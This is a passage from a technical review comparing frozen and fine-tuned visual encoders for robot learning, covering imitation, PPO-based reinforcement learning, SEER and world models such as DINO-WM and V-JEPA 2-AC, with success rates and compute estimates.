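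The original weights still matter. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy from pretrained and from random weights. With a small head, the pretrained weights gave a success rate of 45.8%, against 19.4% for random weights, on four simulated tasks with a WidowX arm, and 49.5% against 20.3% on a humanoid robot in a kitchen. They also tried training the model on questions about robot scenes before it learned any actions. At this stage, low-rank updates produced a better starting point than full fine-tuning, apparently because they preserved more of the original model. The questions had mixed effects. Training the model to point out objects added 3.2 points on long LIBERO tasks but took away 1.0 on the WidowX tasks. Training on robot actions seems to help more reliably than training on questions about robot scenes.

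### Encoders pretrained on robot footage

A lab with enough recordings can also pretrain an encoder on those recordings alone. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20,365 demonstrations with a handheld gripper carrying an iPhone. They trained a ResNet-50 on this footage with MoCo, the contrastive method used to train PVR, and used its output in policies that pick up objects and open and close doors and drawers. They do not specify whether the encoder stays frozen while the policy learns.

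The policies worked in places that were not in their training data. A mobile robot picked up new objects in 83% of 250 trials, opened new doors and drawers in 81% of 100 trials and closed them in 96%. On a Franka arm, the picking policy succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 25% for a version of π0.5. Little of that gap can be attributed to the encoder, because the new policy also receives the point in space where the gripper should make contact, while π0.5 receives an instruction in words.

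Still, the result shows that an encoder doesn't need internet images to support a policy that generalises. Majumdar and colleagues got only 35% on their Franka arm from task frames alone. The obvious difference is the amount and variety of footage. Majumdar and colleagues had a few hundred demonstrations from one laboratory, while Cui and colleagues had 23.1 hours of video from 424 environments. At 30 frames a second, that is about 2.5 million images, nearly twice as many as ImageNet has. The handheld gripper also matches the one on the robot, so there was little visual mismatch between training and use.

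### A decision procedure

The first step is always to test two or three frozen encoders on the task, because switching to a different one sometimes improves results as much as adaptation would. If the best result isn't good enough, the next step depends on the task data and on how much the robot's images differ from the encoder's pretraining images.

| Task data | Robot's images resemble the pretraining images | Robot's images look very different |
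|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 demonstrations per task | Adapters, low-rank updates or cautious fine-tuning | Continued pretraining on the robot's frames, then freezing |
| Thousands of demonstrations across many tasks | Fine-tuning with a low learning rate for the encoder | Fine-tuning, perhaps after continued pretraining |
| Tens of thousands of demonstrations, or hundreds of millions of environment steps | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |

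The boundaries are rough, because no study has compared all of these methods while varying the number of demonstrations. Cautious fine-tuning means shifting the images at random, giving the encoder a much lower learning rate than the head, and perhaps training the head alone first so that an untrained head doesn't change the encoder arbitrarily. Continued pretraining needs only images, so failed attempts and footage without recorded actions are useful too, though a few hundred frames are probably too few.

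How much compute freezing saves depends mostly on the size of the head. A small head trains quickly on stored features, but they can't be reused if the encoder changes during policy training. Continued pretraining avoids this problem because it updates the encoder once, and the new features can then be stored. With a head of a hundred million parameters or more, freezing saves little time, so there is less reason to accept its drawbacks. If memory is the limit, low-rank updates are the first thing to try.

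A large model may also be a poor choice for a narrow task. In *OpenVLA*'s own tests, a much smaller policy trained from scratch succeeded about 97% of the time on three tasks with a single instruction each, compared with 73% for fine-tuned OpenVLA. On three tasks where the instruction specified which of several objects to handle, the small policy succeeded 25% of the time and OpenVLA 67%.

Whichever method performs best in the familiar scene, the frozen encoder is worth including in a second comparison that uses the lighting and objects the robot will encounter in use. Fine-tuning can improve performance in the familiar scene but worsen it in actual use, where it matters.

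## Using a frozen encoder in reinforcement learning and world models

Most of the evidence on frozen encoders comes from policies trained to copy demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the robot gathers its own data by acting, which changes both the amount of task data and the computation needed to run the encoder. Every action produces a new image, and the policy can't choose the next action until the encoder has processed it.

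### How large the budgets get

Most of the work on frozen encoders in reinforcement learning uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), which works in rounds:

1. Many copies of the simulator run the current policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each situation.
3. A few gradient steps make the actions that did better than expected more likely, with a limit on how far the policy may move.
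4. The algorithm discards this experience and starts again with the new policy.

For image navigation, Majumdar and colleagues ran 320 simulators side by side for 64 steps per round, over 25,000 rounds. Each round made two passes over the new data, split into two mini-batches. The totals are

**320 × 64 × 25,000 = 512 million environment steps**

**25,000 × 2 × 2 = 100,000 gradient steps**

A real robot taking one step per second would need 16 years to gather this much experience. The table compares this amount with a smaller reinforcement learning budget and a behavior cloning budget.

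| Experiment | Task data | Gradient steps | Uses of each frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image navigation, VC-1 | 512 million steps | 100,000 | 2 |
| Picking up a box, MVP | 16.4 million steps | 80,000 | 10 |
| Franka Kitchen, R3M, five demonstrations | 250 frames | 20,000 | 2,560 |

How much storing features can save depends on the values in the last column. In the kitchen, it cuts the number of encoder runs by a factor of 2,560. In image navigation, the encoder has to process each new frame once to choose an action, so storing the result avoids only the two later passes. This cuts the number of runs from about 1.5 billion to 512 million, still half as many as in VC-1's entire pretraining. The time saved also depends on the algorithm. In Hansen and colleagues' tests, frozen encoders sped up PPO but slowed down DrQ-v2.

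Even with this much task data, a network trained from scratch doesn't always match a frozen encoder. VC-1's 8-point lead on image navigation is uncertain, because Majumdar and colleagues give the from-scratch score as 62.5 in one table and 65.0 in another. But on mobile picking, with the same number of environment steps, VC-1 leads by 16 points.

### MVP with PPO

Xiao and colleagues tested the first version of MVP on eight simulated tasks, with either a Franka arm and gripper or a Kuka arm and four-fingered hand. Their policy received the encoder's class token and the joint positions and velocities. Each training round collected 32 steps from each of 256 simulators and made 40 gradient updates. Training took 500 to 2,000 rounds depending on the task, or about 4 to 16 million environment steps.

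Learning from images was slow even with a frozen encoder. About 8 million steps took five hours on one graphics card, whereas a policy that received the simulator's true state trained in about 12 minutes.

On seven of the eight tasks, MVP did better than a transformer of the same size trained to classify ImageNet images, and it matched that transformer on the eighth. It came close to the policy given the true state on five tasks. A frozen encoder with random weights almost never succeeded on six of the tasks, so most of the eight require useful visual features.

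The policy also tolerated some distractor objects it had not seen in training. After learning to pick up a blue box, it succeeded almost as often when a green box or a blue ball of similar size was nearby. When the second object was a larger blue box, success fell to about 50%, the rate expected if the robot chose between the boxes at random. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the single wrist camera, which can't easily distinguish a larger box from a closer one.

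MVP also beat RAD and CURL, two methods that train the encoder on the robot's own images, when all were given the same number of environment steps. RAD randomly alters the images during reinforcement learning, and CURL adds a contrastive loss. MVP used one graphics card, while the other methods needed eight because training an encoder takes much more memory than running it.

This comparison is good evidence for freezing a vision transformer, but weaker evidence against training from scratch. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt both rival methods with PPO and MVP's transformer, although the originals used small convolutional networks. Hansen and colleagues later got better from-scratch results on the same eight tasks with a six-layer convolutional network. The comparison also does not count the 1.1 billion image presentations used to pretrain MVP. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that training on the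 task might work better with enough data.

Unfreezing MVP's encoder failed on the one task tested, picking with the Franka arm. The loss at first broke down numerically. Lowering the learning rate let training finish, but success stayed at zero in all three runs, whether the encoder started from random or pretrained weights. The same pretrained weights worked when frozen, so the problem must have been how training changed them. Fine-tuning VC-1 on image navigation, by contrast, raised success by 11 points. That run had about 30 times as many environment steps, which may explain the different result, but the task and training recipe also differed.

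### Freezing the encoder partway through training

A robot can also train its own encoder and then freeze it. *Improving Computational Efficiency in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Stored Embeddings* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for this called SEER. SEER applies to algorithms that keep old experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. After a chosen number of steps, it freezes the encoder, converts every buffered image into features, and stores only features from then on.

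To see the saving, let one run of the encoder cost *E*, and count a backward pass as twice a forward pass. With batches of *b* examples, *F* forward passes and *B* backward passes per update, and one update per environment step, the encoder's cost per step is

**before freezing: E × (bF + 2bB + 1)**

**after freezing: E × (1 + KN)**

The 1 in both lines is the encoder run used to choose the next action. *K* is the number of altered copies of each image that SEER encodes, and *N* is the number of separate encoders in the algorithm. With a batch size of 32 and two forward passes and one backward pass per update, each step takes 129 *E* of computation before freezing. After freezing, with four copies and one encoder, each step takes 5 *E*.

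The four copies preserve some of the benefit of random image shifts, which would otherwise be impossible with stored features. Lili Chen and colleagues found that four copies were usually enough to match the standard algorithms, which is encouraging for storing altered copies of demonstrations in the same way.

SEER was tested on Atari games and DeepMind Control. With the same number of arithmetic operations, it raised the average score in each of the eight games in the paper's main table, for example from 146 to 277 on Bank Heist. Each score comes from only five runs, so some of the smaller gains could be chance. The benefit is smaller when measured in hours, because SEER doesn't speed up the simulator.

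SEER works because the encoder settles early. On two games and one control task, the parts of the image that most activated the encoder changed a lot during the first fifth of training and little after that. But the best time to freeze the encoder ranged from 10,000 to 80,000 steps across the control tasks, and Lili Chen and colleagues report results for the best time they tried. A new user would have to search for that time, which would offset some of the computation SEER saves.

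An encoder trained for 60,000 steps on making a simulated walker stand was also frozen and reused to teach the walker to walk, and even a different body to hop. This took less computation than training from scratch. It is pretraining on a very small scale, with images that closely match the new task.

### Frozen encoders in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after an action. The policy can train on these predictions, which can reduce the number of environment steps a robot needs. DreamerV3 turns each image into a compact state, learns to predict the next state and the reward, and trains its policy on predicted sequences of 15 steps. TD-MPC2 uses its model to compare short action sequences before each move and favours those with the highest predicted reward.

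Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found no benefit from pretrained features, which might have been expected to help by leaving the model mainly to learn how the world moves. They replaced most of each algorithm's encoder with a frozen one and trained a linear layer on top. They tested twelve published encoders, including VC-1, R3M, VIP, CLIP and DINOv2, plus an autoencoder trained on images from the task itself.

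The tests covered five DeepMind Control tasks, four arm tasks from the ManiSkill2 suite and one object-collecting task in a simple 3D building. Agents trained for 3 million steps on DeepMind Control and 5 million on the rest. Colours, sizes or object arrangements varied during training, and the researchers held back about 20% of the variations for a separate test. For DreamerV3, they trained six agents per encoder on nine of the tasks and tested each in 200 episodes.

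The encoders learned from scratch were usually at least as data-efficient as the frozen ones, most clearly on DeepMind Control. They also had the highest average scores in the held-out variations. VC-1 was the only pretrained encoder that did well in the held-out variations of both DeepMind Control and ManiSkill2. The from-scratch encoders achieved their results with smaller images, 64 or 128 pixels wide instead of 256.

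Unfamiliar images can't fully explain the result, because the autoencoder was trained on the task's own images and still did worse. The linear layer wasn't too simple either, because replacing it with several layers made almost no difference in a check with VC-1.

Schneider and colleagues suggest that frozen features lack information about reward. An encoder trained with the rest of the algorithm learns partly from errors in predicted reward, which trains it to represent whatever the reward depends on. To test this, they trained agents to swing up a pendulum and measured the agents' prediction errors on 200 recorded trajectories. Encoders with larger reward errors tended to have lower task scores (correlation −0.66). Errors in predicting the next state were only weakly related to the scores (−0.22).

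The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The reported p-values imply about 17 data points, so the first correlation could be anywhere from −0.87 to −0.26 and the second from −0.63 to 0.29. These ranges overlap substantially. The prediction errors also come from one task that was not among the ten. One encoder trained to outline surfaces had low reward-prediction errors but performed poorly.

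The way the features entered the models may also have mattered. VC-1, DINOv2 and almost all the other encoders supplied one vector per image, which can lose the exact positions of objects. DreamerV3 normally learns partly by reconstructing the camera image, but with a frozen encoder it reconstructed only this vector. Reconstructing the vector could not recover details missing from it, such as the angle of a joint.

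### Planning with predicted features

Two other world models keep their encoders frozen and get good results without any reward. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, start from recorded sequences of images and actions. A frozen DINOv2 encoder, *E*, turns each image *x* into 196 patch features, and a transformer, *P*, learns to predict the patch features of a later image from the recent ones and the actions *a*:

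**loss = ‖P(E(x_now), a) − E(x_next)‖²**

Freezing has a useful side effect here. If the encoder could change, it could make this loss zero by giving every image the same features, which would make the predictions perfect and useless. A frozen encoder can't do that. (V-JEPA 2's own pretraining has the same problem, and avoids it by predicting the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder.)

To use the model, someone gives the robot a picture of the desired result, such as a block in its target position. The robot then plans as follows:

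1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Draw many random action sequences.
3. Use *P* to predict the features that each sequence would lead to.
4. Keep the sequences whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal.
5. Draw new sequences similar to these, and repeat several times.
6. Carry out the first action or actions of the best plan, take a new image and plan again.

The distance to the goal features serves as the reward, so the same model can be used for any goal that an image can show. Steps 2 to 5 are called the cross-entropy method. Zhou and colleagues also tried improving the actions by gradient descent, which did much worse. On pushing a T-shaped block without replanning, gradient descent succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 86% for the cross-entropy method.

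The next table gives percentage success rates in simulation over 50 pairs of starting and goal positions per task. The first four rows use the same kind of world model with different frozen features.

| Features | Maze | Room with a wall | Two-joint arm | Pushing a T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M, pooled | 94 | 34 | 40 | 42 |
| ImageNet ResNet-18, pooled | 98 | 12 | 6 | 20 |
| DINOv2, class token | 96 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
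| DINOv2, patches | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 |
| DreamerV3, own encoder, no rewards | 100 | 100 | 64 | 30 |

The third and fourth rows use the same encoder, so the gain of up to 46 points comes from keeping the patch features instead of pooling them. All the features work in the maze, where the model only has to follow a ball. The pushing task needs precise positions, and pooling cuts its success rate by about half.

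These models still need a lot of task data. On the pushing task, success was 8% with 200 recorded sequences, 48% with 1,000 and 92% with 18,500. The largest set has between 2 and 6 million steps, roughly comparable to the 3 to 5 million that Schneider and colleagues gave their agents. It also came from replaying expert demonstrations with added noise, so it contained many useful pushes. On block shapes missing from the training data, a similar model had the highest success rate, but that was only 34%, compared with 18% for the next best.

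*DINO-WM* provides strong evidence that patch features work better than pooled features, but weaker evidence that pretraining helps, because it doesn't test the same world model with an encoder trained from scratch.

### V-JEPA 2-AC on real arms

*V-JEPA 2* applies the same idea to a real Franka arm. Its encoder, with about a billion parameters, stays frozen while a 300-million-parameter predictor learns the effects of actions. The predictor was trained on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of people steering Franka arms. The video includes failed attempts, and the training used no rewards or task labels. At four frames a second, 62 hours is about 890,000 frames, less than a five-hundredth of the number of environment steps in VC-1's navigation run.

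The team then tested the model, called V-JEPA 2-AC, without further training in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid. They compared it with Octo, a policy pretrained on more than a million robot recordings and then trained by behaviour cloning on all of Droid. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
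| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The difference on placing a cup is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% intervals are 58 to 92% for V-JEPA 2-AC and 5 to 36% for Octo. We don't know how much of it comes from the frozen encoder, because the two systems also differ in size, pretraining and how they choose actions. The box results show that the set-up matters a lot, because V-JEPA 2-AC scored 25% on grasping a box but 65% on the longer task of placing one, which also requires grasping it.

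For the longer task, the robot also had help from two pictures besides the final goal, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. It switched between the pictures after a fixed number of steps. Without them, it would have to plan much further ahead, and as plans get longer, prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

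Planning is also slow. V-JEPA 2-AC needs 16 seconds per action on one graphics card, so the 18 steps of a pick-and-place attempt take almost five minutes. Cosmos, a video-generation model adapted to plan in the same way, needed four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place trial. *Patch Policy*, which maps frozen features directly to actions, takes 11 milliseconds. V-JEPA 2-AC is also sensitive to the camera's position, and the team manually tried several positions before finding one that worked.

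### Why the results differ

Both studies tested DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, with opposite results. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, the two models, trained with rewards and their own encoders, matched or beat the versions with frozen features. Zhou and colleagues trained them on recorded data without rewards, and TD-MPC2 failed on every task. This fits the reward explanation, since TD-MPC2 depends on rewards to learn what to represent. A pretrained encoder helps when there is no reward to learn from, but may add little when there is one.

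A frozen encoder also needs to capture less when the goal is an image. Its features only have to place similar scenes close together, which DINOv2's training already encourages. Predicting a reward may require a detail that pretraining did not encourage the features to emphasise, such as the speed of a walking body.

The other obvious difference is the use of patch features. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC both keep them, while most of the encoders that failed in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 supplied a single vector. DINO-WM had a much lower success rate on three of the four tasks in the table when it used DINOv2's class token instead of patch features. Giving DreamerV3 frozen patch features, with rewards and the same number of environment steps, would show whether pooling or missing reward information was the larger problem.
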